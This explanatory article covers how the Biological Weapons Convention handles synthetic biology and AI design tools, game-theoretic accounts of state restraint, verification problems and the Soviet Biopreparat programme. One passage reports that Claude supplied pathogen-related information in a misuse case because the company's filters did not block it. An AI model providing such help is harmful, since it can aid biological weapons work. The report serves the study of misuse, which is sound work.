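# International governance of synthetic biology and AI-enabled biodesign: why great powers endorse restraint and compete to lead

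## What synthetic biology and AI design tools do, and which rules apply

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts, genomes or whole organisms, often from DNA made to order by machine. Artificial intelligence now does part of the design work. Governments value synthetic biology as a source of medicines, crops and industrial materials, but they also fear it because the skills used to build a useful microbe could help build a harmful one. The main international rules are much older than these tools. A 1925 protocol bans the use of biological weapons, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans states from developing, producing or keeping them. Almost every state belongs to the BWC, including the United States, China and Russia, and some of these governments also treat leadership in biotechnology as a national goal.

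### From a sequence on a screen to a living cell

DNA stores instructions as a sequence made up of four kinds of chemical letters. Cells use stretches of that sequence, called genes, to make proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. A protein's shape largely determines what it does. Enzymes, for example, are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Biologists therefore change the DNA sequence when they want a cell to do something new.

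Researchers work in a cycle, starting by using a computer to design a DNA sequence that they expect to do the job. They usually order the DNA from a company that synthesises it, and they put it into a host cell, often a common laboratory yeast or bacterium. They then grow the cells, measure how well the new gene works, and use the results in the next design. Many first designs fail, so progress depends on how many rounds a laboratory can run and how good its starting guesses are.

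AI mainly adds better guesses. It can also help later in the cycle, by running laboratory robots or using the last set of measurements to choose the next experiment. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate for the separate treaty on chemical weapons, had a group of scientific advisers study AI for more than a year. Their report covers automated and remote laboratories and the prediction of molecular properties, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Laboratory work is still necessary because a designed sequence remains a prediction until someone builds and tests it.

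Two kinds of AI system matter here. A biological design tool is trained on biological data, such as the sequences and structures of known proteins, and predicts or generates sequences or structures of proteins, genes or genomes. A general-purpose language model is trained mostly on text, and its inputs and outputs are mostly words and computer code.

Suppose a company wants an enzyme for washing powder that removes starch stains in cold water. Its scientists could give a design tool the amino-acid sequence of an existing enzyme and the property they want. The tool would return a list of altered sequences, perhaps ranked by predicted stability, or a predicted shape for each, without explanation or instructions. A language model, asked about the same problem in plain English, could describe the enzymes that manufacturers already use, plan an experiment, write code to analyse the results or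 suggest why the last batch failed. Design tools are therefore most useful to people who already know what to request and how to test it, while a language model can supply some of that knowledge to people who lack it. A language model can also write the input for a design tool, run the tool and explain its output, so the division is not firm. How much either would help an attacker is a separate question, and the evidence is disputed.

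### One laboratory, two possible purposes

Biology of this kind is dual-use, meaning it can serve peaceful and hostile purposes, often with the same equipment and knowledge. A team developing a vaccine may need to grow a dangerous pathogen (a disease-causing microbe), store it safely, study how it causes disease and test countermeasures in animals. A weapons programme would need many of the same rooms, machines and trained people. Defence research most closely resembles weapons work, because a laboratory must hold some of a pathogen to test a vaccine or detector against it. A visitor could not confidently tell the two apart from the equipment alone, but would learn more from the quantities involved, the records and the plans for the product.

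Synthetic biology has enough peaceful uses that no government seriously proposes to give them up. *Can the Biological Weapons Convention address new biothreats?* (Saunders, 2021), by Emma Saunders of the London institute Chatham House, points to its use in vaccine development during the COVID-19 pandemic. Daniel Feakes, who headed the BWC's support staff in 2018, made a similar point about the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He told UN News that states cannot ban gene editing because it can do "so much good" and must manage its use instead. He added that no state claims to need biological weapons.

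AI design raises the same problem. Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, who chairs the current negotiations on strengthening the BWC, opened their August 2026 session by citing recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He said that combining AI and biology creates both new security problems and scientific and medical opportunities, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie.

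### What the 1972 treaty forbids and what it protects

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their development or stockpiling. The BWC banned both for biological weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes it as the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Its articles do not expressly forbid use, but members later declared at a Review Conference, a meeting they hold about every five years, that use would break the treaty because nobody can use a weapon without first possessing it.

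Under Article I, the central ban, members undertake never to develop, make, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins (poisons that living things make) if the kind or the amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic means preventing disease, as a vaccine does. The article also covers weapons and means of delivery for such agents. It lists no forbidden organisms and applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production". The same rule therefore covers a virus from a sick animal and one that a computer designed and a machine synthesised, which nobody could have made in 1972.

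Because the ban is defined by purpose, the same material can be lawful in one laboratory and unlawful in another. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological risks, concludes that the definition is resilient enough to cover future technology and that states should keep it. It also concludes that the treaty's critical weakness is the difficulty of proving malicious intent and the resulting lack of verification. Verification means procedures for judging whether states keep a treaty, such as declarations, visits and inspections.

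The next three articles extend the ban. Article II obliged members to destroy any biological weapons they had, or divert them to peaceful purposes, within nine months of the treaty's entry into force. Article III forbids members to transfer such weapons to anyone, or to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to make or acquire them. Article IV requires each state to take any measures necessary to prevent forbidden activity on its own territory and anywhere else under its control. The ban reaches companies, universities and individuals through this article, which leaves the choice of laws to each government. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists national implementation among the things the treaty's effectiveness has always depended on.

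Articles V and VI of the BWC cover suspicion between members. Article V commits them to consult each other, in pairs or as a group, about any problem with the treaty. If a state is still not satisfied, Article VI lets it ask the United Nations Security Council to investigate an alleged breach, and every member undertakes to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. This process has a political weakness, because the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom are all BWC members and each can veto a Council resolution. Article VII requires members to assist a state that a violation has exposed to danger.

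Article X gives members the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology, and requires them to facilitate it. They must also avoid hampering one another's economic and technological development. These duties can conflict with Article III, because one government may see the export of a fermenter or a gene-synthesis machine as ordinary trade while another sees it as help for a weapons programme. Exporting countries want to keep the final say over such transfers, and importing countries complain of refusals. The dispute was still unresolved in the talks of August 2026.

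Article X also removes part of the apparent contradiction in how governments behave. The BWC does not require members to hold back in biotechnology, so a member can spend heavily to lead the world in synthetic biology without breaching it, provided that its purposes are peaceful or protective. Other states cannot easily confirm those purposes.

No article of the Biological Weapons Convention mentions software or data. An AI model is not a biological agent or a toxin, so the treaty covers design tools mainly through what people do with them. A state that used one to develop a weapon would violate Article I, and a state that supplied one to help somebody else make a weapon would violate Article III. The treaty sets no rule for a company that, without hostile intent, publishes a powerful tool for anyone to use, so any restriction would have to come from national law or from the company.

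### Four officials and an inspectorate

The BWC has 189 member states. Four more states, including Egypt and Syria, have signed but not ratified it, and Israel has done neither. Despite this near-universal membership, the treaty has no international organisation to implement it, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The unit dates from 2006 and works from the Geneva branch of the UN disarmament office, funded by the members. It prepares meetings, encourages more states to join and handles the members' yearly reports. In 2022 the members agreed to increase its staff from three to four.

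Those yearly reports are the confidence-building measures (CBMs), which members agreed on at the 1986 Review Conference to reduce doubts and suspicions. States use them to describe their research centres, biological defence programmes, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws and past weapons programmes. These subjects are well chosen because they cover the areas where peaceful and hostile work look most alike. But as of September 2025, the highest number of reports in any year was 113, from about three-fifths of members. No inspectors check the reports against the laboratories they describe, and members have no duty to admit outsiders to do so.

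By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare their relevant stocks and facilities, and the OPCW sends inspectors to check the declarations.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Member states | 189 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | Support unit of four | OPCW, about 500 in 2018 |
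| Routine inspections | None | 200 of industry planned for 2025, 241 for 2027 |
| Information from members | Yearly reports that nobody checks on site | Declarations that inspectors check |

By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). But declarations can be incomplete. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the weapons it declared, but inspectors then reported, year after year, that its declaration was neither accurate nor complete. In several cases they also identified the Syrian armed forces as the perpetrators of chemical attacks. In March 2026, after the fall of the government that had made the declaration, 19 of the 26 issues the inspectors had raised about it were still unresolved. The OPCW also has no authority to open a case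 on its own initiative. It has followed allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war, but has not received a sufficiently substantiated request that would let it do more.

Inspectors did not prevent Syria from cheating, but they did establish that it had cheated, on evidence that other governments could examine. The BWC has no body that could do the same. The nearest substitute is a mechanism that lets the UN Secretary-General send experts to investigate an alleged use of biological weapons. It has no standing inspectorate and relies on specialists and laboratories that governments nominate. It also covers only use, so it does not apply to a secret programme whose weapons have not been used.

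Intent, which NTI emphasizes, does not fully explain why biology has no inspectorate. The chemical treaty also defines its weapons largely by purpose, yet it has inspectors, as well as lists of chemicals and a duty to declare. Part of the difference is physical. Microbes multiply, so counting what is in a freezer reveals little about what a laboratory could produce, and the BWC's support unit describes biological weapons as relatively easy to develop, transfer and conceal. The rest is political, since states negotiated over a legally binding protocol to strengthen the BWC until the talks stopped in 2001.

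Toxins are an exception, because both treaties cover them. In February 2026 five European governments said they had concluded that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. The OPCW's Director-General replied that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people falls under the chemical treaty, whether an animal or a laboratory made it, and that states can still take up the case under the BWC as well. The OPCW has begun to test laboratories on their ability to identify biological toxins, and 28 laboratories from 21 countries took part in the first trial. No treaty body does anything comparable for bacteria and viruses.

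### Decision by consensus

Any change to these arrangements has to pass through meetings that decide by consensus, without a vote. A proposal succeeds if no delegation objects, so a state can let through a text it dislikes by staying silent, or block one that every other state wants. CBW Events explains that delegations rarely get everything they ask for, and that they can agree when each thinks the gains in a package outweigh the losses.

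The 2022 Review Conference showed both effects. Disputes over allegations that some states were pursuing weapons-related research prevented agreement on the usual article-by-article review of the treaty, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, a policy brief from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Members still agreed to create a Working Group to propose ways of strengthening the BWC.

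In such a negotiation, delegations approve individual paragraphs only provisionally. If the whole document fails, no state has to stand by what it accepted along the way, so a government can cooperate for years and still withhold its consent at the end. The treaty can also be amended under Article XI. An amendment enters into force once a majority of members has accepted it, but it binds only the states that accept it. A majority could in principle adopt inspections for itself this way, but the states it most wanted to inspect could stay out.

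## Why a state may endorse restraint and still compete

The Biological Weapons Convention protects peaceful work, so states that race to lead in biotechnology break no promise. This explains much of what governments do in public, but not why they suspect one another's laboratories, why they have failed to agree on inspections, or why the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme after joining. Other explanations try to account for these facts, and they suggest different remedies. If states gave up biological weapons because the weapons work poorly, a technical advance that improved them would endanger the treaty. If states hide programmes mainly because they fear each other, reassurance might do more good than threats.

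### Promises that cost little

Nathan Paxton, who directs global biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), doubts that biological weapons are obviously useful. He writes in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) that they could be devastating and cheap to produce, but are unpredictable in use and slow compared with other weapons. A commander who wants to stop an advancing column needs an effect within hours and in a known place. A state with missiles and aircraft therefore gives up little by renouncing disease as a weapon. On this account, restraint is sincere but conditional, and it could weaken if somebody made biological weapons faster or easier to control.

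A taboo, the shared belief that a weapon is illegitimate however well it works, would be a sturdier restraint. A government that openly pursued such a weapon would lose allies, standing and perhaps the cooperation of its own scientists. The UN official Daniel Feakes's remark that no state claims to need biological weapons fits a taboo, but it fits low military value equally well. The two explanations can be distinguished only where officials believed the weapon would help them and refused it anyway. A government might hide a programme because exposure would disgrace it, but secrecy alone does not show this, since states routinely conceal arms programmes of every kind, as the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). A taboo may also lead a government to hide a programme rather than end it.

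Governments may endorse a ban for the more selfish reason that it restricts their rivals more than it restricts them. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as the three purposes states pursue in arms talks. He finds that policymakers usually mix them, as the Nixon administration did when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. A country that leads in nuclear and conventional arms has an obvious interest in denying weaker states a cheap alternative. But a ban nobody can check may put that country at a disadvantage. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, complains that Washington is reluctant to act on violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. This complaint is about arms control in general, so using it to explain American policy on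 the BWC would require evidence from that treaty. The two claims are compatible, since a government may join a treaty expecting an advantage and then find that the treaty mostly restricts its own conduct.

### Keeping the option, or failing to close it

Hedging means keeping the ability to build a weapon quickly without building it. This is easy in biology because a country with vaccine plants, trained microbiologists and companies that synthesise DNA has much of the ability whether or not anybody planned it. The existence of such an industry is therefore almost no evidence of whether the country is hedging. Better evidence would be something peaceful demand does not explain, such as idle production lines under military control or written plans to convert a civilian plant.

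Iraq is a case where the intention to hedge is documented. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors were supposed to end its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman draw on the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion. The group found that Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but had kept the people who knew how to rebuild them and planned to start again once sanctions ended. A search for weapons alone would have missed this danger because no stockpile remained.

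A government rarely acts as a single decision-maker with a single plan. A foreign ministry may negotiate a ban in good faith while a weapons institute protects its budget and staff. Paxton lists bureaucratic autonomy among the goals that can lead to a biological weapon, along with security, prestige, regime survival and electoral success. Agencies can obstruct agreements for similar reasons. In the 1980s the Soviet military resisted on-site inspections under a proposed missile treaty, ostensibly to guard its secrets. According to memoirs and Politburo records that Coe and Vaynman cite, the political leadership eventually decided that the resistance had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence. The leaders then overruled the military, whose resistance had delayed the agreement for years but could not prevent it.

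### When defence looks like attack

A security dilemma can arise without a bad motive on either side. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defines it as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. In one of his examples, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, so Germany had reason to worry whatever Britain intended. A laboratory for biological defence can alarm a rival in the same way.

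In Jervis's account, the security dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking, because a state can then be safe without matching everything its rival does. It also eases when defensive equipment looks different from offensive equipment. Jervis considers this second condition more powerful, because it lets peaceful states recognise each other and get warning when another state prepares to attack. Biology meets it poorly, because defence research and weapons work look so alike.

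Defences such as vaccines, disease surveillance and well-stocked hospitals reduce what a country would lose if a rival cheated. Jervis thinks a state that can survive being deceived can wait for clear evidence before it reacts. But some of these defences depend on research that alarms other states.

A state could try to prove its good intentions by giving something up. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, is less hopeful than Jervis about how often this works. He argues that where defence has the advantage, all states adopt defensive forces, so a peaceful state must make large concessions to distinguish itself. It can reveal its motives safely only when offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. If he is right, a country that opened its biodefence laboratories or cut their work might put itself at risk and still leave its rival in doubt.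 Jervis adds that leaders cannot bind their successors, so no gesture can guarantee a state's future intentions.

These explanations predict different things, although a single government's behaviour may fit several of them.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful leadership breaks no promise | Spending is public and leads to medicines, crops or materials | Money goes to secret work with no protective or commercial purpose |
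| The weapons have low military value | Planners reject them as unreliable, and interest rises when they become easier to control | A state with strong forces of other kinds still pays for a large programme |
| A taboo makes open pursuit costly | Officials refuse a weapon that they think would be useful | States defend their programmes openly, or lose little when others expose them |
| The ban restricts rivals more | Negotiators seek limits where a rival leads | A government accepts costly limits where it leads itself |
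| Hedging | Conversion plans, or spare capacity under military control | Capacity matches peaceful demand, and no plan exists to convert it |
| Security dilemma | Programmes grow after a rival's defensive steps and shrink after reassurance | A programme continues whatever the rival does |
| Bureaucracies pursue their own aims | A programme survives orders to stop it, or leaders do not know its extent | Leaders order and fund it for a clear strategic purpose |

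Most of the decisive evidence is in budgets, orders and minutes that governments keep secret for decades. Public speeches and treaty votes rarely show which explanation is right, because a sincere state and a cheating one would speak and vote in much the same way.

### A two-state example

In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and favoured building. Jervis, who reprints the passage, observes that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, which strongly biased the result.

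Suppose that two states each choose between restraint and a secret biological weapons programme, without knowing what the other has chosen. A fair comparison has to include all four possible outcomes. The payoffs below are illustrative and do not measure any real country's interests. Higher numbers are better for the state that is choosing.

| The state's choice | If the other restrains | If the other hides a programme |
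|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Hide, when hiding alone brings a small gain | 2 | 1 |
| Hide, when hiding alone brings a large gain | 4 | 1 |

In the first case, where the gain is small, let *p* be the state's estimate of the probability that the other side restrains itself. Restraint is worth 3 if the other side also restrains itself and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 3*p*. Hiding is worth 2 if the other side restrains itself and 1 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint has the higher expected value when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, which means *p* must be above one half.

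At a probability of 0.6, restraint is worth 1.8 and hiding 1.6, so the state chooses restraint. At 0.4, restraint is worth 1.2 and hiding 1.4, so the state hides. Its weapons, costs and wishes are the same in both cases, and only its opinion of the other side has changed. Jervis calls this situation a Stag Hunt, after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who all keep their posts will catch a stag, but each may chase a rabbit for fear that another will do so first.

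With the large gain, hiding is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is 1 more than restraint however trustworthy the other side seems. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each state does better by cheating although both end up worse off than if neither had cheated. Better relations will not change the choice, but an expected penalty for being discovered can. The state should subtract the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty from the value of hiding. Restraint is the better choice once that product exceeds 1, so for a penalty of 4, the chance of detection must be above one quarter.

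Weaker detection still helps when the gain from hiding is small. If the chance of discovery is one eighth and the penalty is 4, the expected penalty is only one half. That is too little to stop a state that stands to gain 4 by hiding alone, but when the gain is small, it lowers the level of trust needed for restraint from one half to one quarter. Protection against disease also lowers that level. If vaccines and hospitals raise the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 0.5, the trust needed falls from one half to one third, even without inspections.

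States also face this choice more than once. Jervis notes that endless repetition can make a Prisoner's Dilemma resemble a Stag Hunt, because a state that cheats today loses cooperation tomorrow. With these numbers, a state that cheats gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. Restraint is the better choice if the state gives each round more than one third of the weight it gives the round before. Repetition discourages cheating only if the other side notices it, and a hidden programme may run for years before anyone does.

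The example omits several dangers. It includes no terrorist groups or lone scientists, whom mutual restraint between governments would not stop. No laboratory, peaceful or secret, releases a pathogen by accident, and no epidemic spreads back to the country that started it. Adding these dangers would reduce the value of hidden programmes, perhaps below zero, and would also make mutual restraint less safe than its payoff of 3 implies. The two states have identical interests, each acts as a single decision-maker, and neither ever suspects an innocent programme. The example also assumes that the penalty is reliably imposed, which is doubtful under the BWC because of the Security Council veto.

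### Why a state might refuse inspectors it has no reason to fear

States that want restraint often refuse to open their laboratories, even though detection matters so much in the example. Coe and Vaynman try to explain why. Arms are expensive, so rivals could save money by agreeing to limits. They argue that fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole obstacle, because a state can always let the other side inspect it.

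Inspectors, however, seldom see only the forbidden weapon. A visit to a military base may confirm that it holds no banned missiles but also reveal how to attack it. Monitoring must therefore be open enough to make cheating unattractive, without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the agreement. If making cheating unattractive requires more openness than this limit allows, no agreement is possible, even between states that would both benefit from one.

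Their model states the condition for deterring secret cheating as an inequality:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the total saving the agreement creates for both sides, and so the largest reward available for compliance. W is what the cheating state could expect once armed, V is what it gets if the agreement collapses, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward the cheating state risks losing, and the right side is its net gain from trying. Fast, decisive weapons raise the right side. Civilian work that resembles weapons work lowers τ, and therefore the left side, unless inspectors get closer access.

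One of the model's assumptions fits biology poorly: that everyone learns about a weapon as soon as the programme succeeds, because the owner wants to use it in bargaining. That is why λ appears inside the square brackets. A BWC member that built a biological weapon would have strong reasons to keep it secret, since announcing it would mean admitting a violation. If success stays secret, cheating is less likely to be detected, and the agreement needs even closer monitoring than the formula implies.

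The trade-off was at its worst in Iraq in the 1990s, according to Coe and Vaynman's account, which relies heavily on work by the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz. The United States had good reason to want intrusive inspections, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War, and outsiders discovered it only after a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein defected. But the United States was also trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The palaces inspectors needed to search were also his homes, and the security office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. Most of the visits Iraq obstructed involved such sites. American officials generally took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

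Captured recordings support this reading, since they show Saddam and his officials discussing whether inspections would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman also argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. This is harder to accept because Iraq hoped to restart its programmes, which gave it another reason to keep inspectors at a distance.

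The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which the Soviet military had resisted, shows how negotiators can reduce the problem. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not tolerate Soviet inspectors in its sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed only narrower inspections. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones. Some cheating remained possible, but both governments judged the risk acceptable.

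Biology has no obvious equivalent of that sensor. Political scientists who study dual-use technology identify two properties that help to explain why. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which determines what else inspectors might learn. Warships are easy to recognise, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could rely on spies and newspapers. Nuclear fuel plants are hard to classify by sight because the same plant can supply a power station or a bomb, but they are few, expensive and fairly separate from the rest of the economy. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they raised no concerns about their other defences, and non-nuclear states accepted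 inspections.

Military and civilian uses of modern biotechnology look alike, and the technology is used in hospitals, farms, factories and defence laboratories. Inspectors would need close access, which could expose commercial processes or gaps in a country's protection against disease. This would explain why the BWC has no inspections. But the chemical treaty has inspectors, even though chemistry is at least as widespread in industry and companies pressed for rules to protect their trade secrets. Chemical weapons had a limited role in most armed forces, which reduced the military risk of inspections. Biological weapons would probably also be confined to specialised units, so the spread of civilian industry alone cannot explain the difference between the two treaties.

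*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that rivals must be willing in principle to strike a bargain before it is useful to ask how to enforce it. Coe and Vaynman almost reverse this, arguing that domestic opponents can block agreements mainly because secure and convincing monitoring is so hard to design. The disagreement can be tested by offering a government a method of inspection that would expose nothing sensitive. A government that rejects the method is probably unwilling to make a deal at all, while one that accepts it after years of refusal was probably worried about its secrets. Vaynman's later work gives politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, her 2026 book argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make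 arms control possible between enemies.

### Judging intentions during an AI race

Without inspections, states must judge one another's intentions from a distance, and Paxton thinks they will often do it badly. He writes that biological tools are so dual-use that their use reveals almost nothing about the user's purpose, and that states decide whether to seek a weapon as part of their long-term strategy, not in the laboratory. A state's intentions may change when its strategy does.

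He illustrates the difficulty with a September 2026 report by the American AI company Anthropic on misuse of its language model, Claude. The company considered the pathogens involved, what the model could contribute, the user's country, the institution's standing, the maturity of the research and any attempt to hide an identity or location. In one case Claude still supplied information because the research could serve a peaceful purpose and the company's filters did not block it.

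The example shows that tools are poor evidence of purpose, which is a more modest claim than Paxton's. Anthropic evidently learned something from context, and a pattern of concealment is more informative than any single experiment. But the example concerns users of a commercial product, whose requests the company can examine. A foreign government has no comparable record of what happens inside a closed state laboratory, so the example cannot show how well intelligence agencies judge the purposes of states.

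Paxton's second argument is that rivalry over AI could change China's view of whether the United States would seek a biological weapon, even if American biological research had not changed. Americans as different as Senator Ted Cruz and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, want the United States to keep its lead in AI and deny China the benefits. Prominent people also put the chance that AI will end humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. A government shut out of a technology that its rival describes in those terms may see a threat, despite any assurances. Paxton relies on Jervis's earlier work on misperception, which found that leaders tend to assume the worst and carry suspicion from one area of rivalry into another.

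In the two-state example, this is a fall in *p*. A drop from 0.6 to 0.4 is enough to reverse the state's choice if hiding alone brings a small gain. It would make no difference if the gain is large, because the state would already prefer to hide unless it expected to be caught. Paxton's title puts perception ahead of capability, but capability could matter just as much. If AI made biological weapons more predictable, it could raise the gain from hiding alone from 2 to 4, and reassurance would then no longer be enough.

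American speeches show what Beijing has heard, but they cannot show whether Chinese officials actually reason this way. Paxton allows that China may see the rivalry mostly in economic or geopolitical terms, and he presents the spread of suspicion to biology as a possibility. Stronger evidence would be Chinese military or official writing that connects American restrictions on AI with a belief that Washington wants biological weapons, or new Chinese biodefence spending that planners justify on those grounds. Complaints about lost trade and suspicions of American laboratories that began before the AI race would not count. If Chinese officials objected loudly to the restrictions but did not change their assessments of American biological research, Paxton's prediction would have failed.

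## The Soviet weapons programme under the 1972 treaty

In November 1969 the United States unilaterally gave up biological weapons. The Soviet Union later signed the BWC, but at about the same time its leaders secretly decided to expand their biological weapons programme. Both governments had large nuclear arsenals and could have done without biological weapons, so low military value alone cannot explain why only one gave them up.

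### What the Americans gave up, and why

Melvin Laird, the American defence secretary, asked for an immediate review of the country's chemical and biological weapons. His request is the first document listed in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's report of 10 November 1969, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents*, covered existing programmes, ideas for using the weapons and alternatives to current policy. On 25 November President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all methods of biological warfare, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defence, such as immunisation.

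Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, quotes a blunter reason, that they "lacked military usefulness". Nixon's policy on chemical weapons supports this practical explanation. His formal order, the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, kept a chemical programme to deter other countries and to retaliate if deterrence failed. A general revulsion against poison and disease would have been a reason to give up both kinds of weapon. But an uncontrollable weapon is both less useful and easier to condemn, so the practical and moral reasons are hard to separate.

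Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, although negotiators had until then always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the two superpowers then removed on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. American officials thought Moscow was unlikely to accept inspectors, and Cross (2021) reports that their negotiator, James Leonard, called the result a "gentleman's agreement". The United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons, so an unverified Soviet promise probably looked better than none.

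### Biopreparat

The Soviet programme began in 1928 and was in decline by the late 1960s. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in it, claimed that military commanders had considered closing it. Zilinskas thinks senior officers had lost interest because nuclear weapons seemed far superior. Soviet biology was also weak, because the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin and Khrushchev to suppress genetics.

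Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist with contacts in the West and access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted to close the gap. American laboratories were developing genetic engineering, a new set of techniques for altering an organism's genes. Ovchinnikov apparently argued that the American military would probably use it for weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. He reportedly made this case to the Communist Party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, in a memorandum modelled on a physicist's 1938 appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons. His main military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and had to defend it against colleagues who thought it useless.

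A top-secret Soviet edict of 1971 gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but answered to the military directorate in charge of biological weapons. The cover was believable because the country already had a large industry making medicines and food supplements from microbes. A separate edict of 1974 promoted the same new techniques in medicine, farming and industry. The Soviet Union was therefore building a peaceful biotechnology sector and a weapons programme at the same time, with some of the same scientists. The weapons work became a violation of the BWC when the treaty took effect in March 1975.

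Biopreparat's scientists used genetic engineering to try to make microbes more suitable for war than natural ones. They had some success in the laboratory, but the armed forces' gains are easy to exaggerate. Leitenberg found that the Soviet stockpile in 1990 still consisted of strains that had not been genetically modified.

Estimates of the programme's size agree fairly well. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities under three ministries and Biopreparat, plus a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives five military facilities and nearly 50 nominally civilian ones, including institutes of the Academy of Sciences. In his memoir *Biohazard*, Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy chief, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. This agreement is limited evidence because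 much of what outsiders know comes from the same small group of defectors and former employees. The counts also do not show how much of each facility's work was for weapons. It is safer to say, as the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) does, that the programme's capabilities were far beyond those of any other known programme.

In addition to its existing stocks of biological weapons, the Soviet Union kept at least seven or eight factories as a hedge, ready to start production on orders from Moscow before a major war. Leitenberg puts their combined capacity at thousands of tons.

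### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax, a bacterial disease mainly of grazing animals, killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million east of the Ural Mountains. Reports reached the Western press early in 1980. Soviet journals reported that people had eaten contaminated meat or touched sick animals. American agencies said the victims had inhaled anthrax spores that escaped by accident from a military microbiology facility in the city.

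In 1988 two Soviet physicians told American specialists that there had been 96 anthrax cases in Sverdlovsk, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, and that 64 of the intestinal patients had died. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues heard them and found their account plausible, but wanted more evidence. They could not begin investigating in Sverdlovsk until June 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

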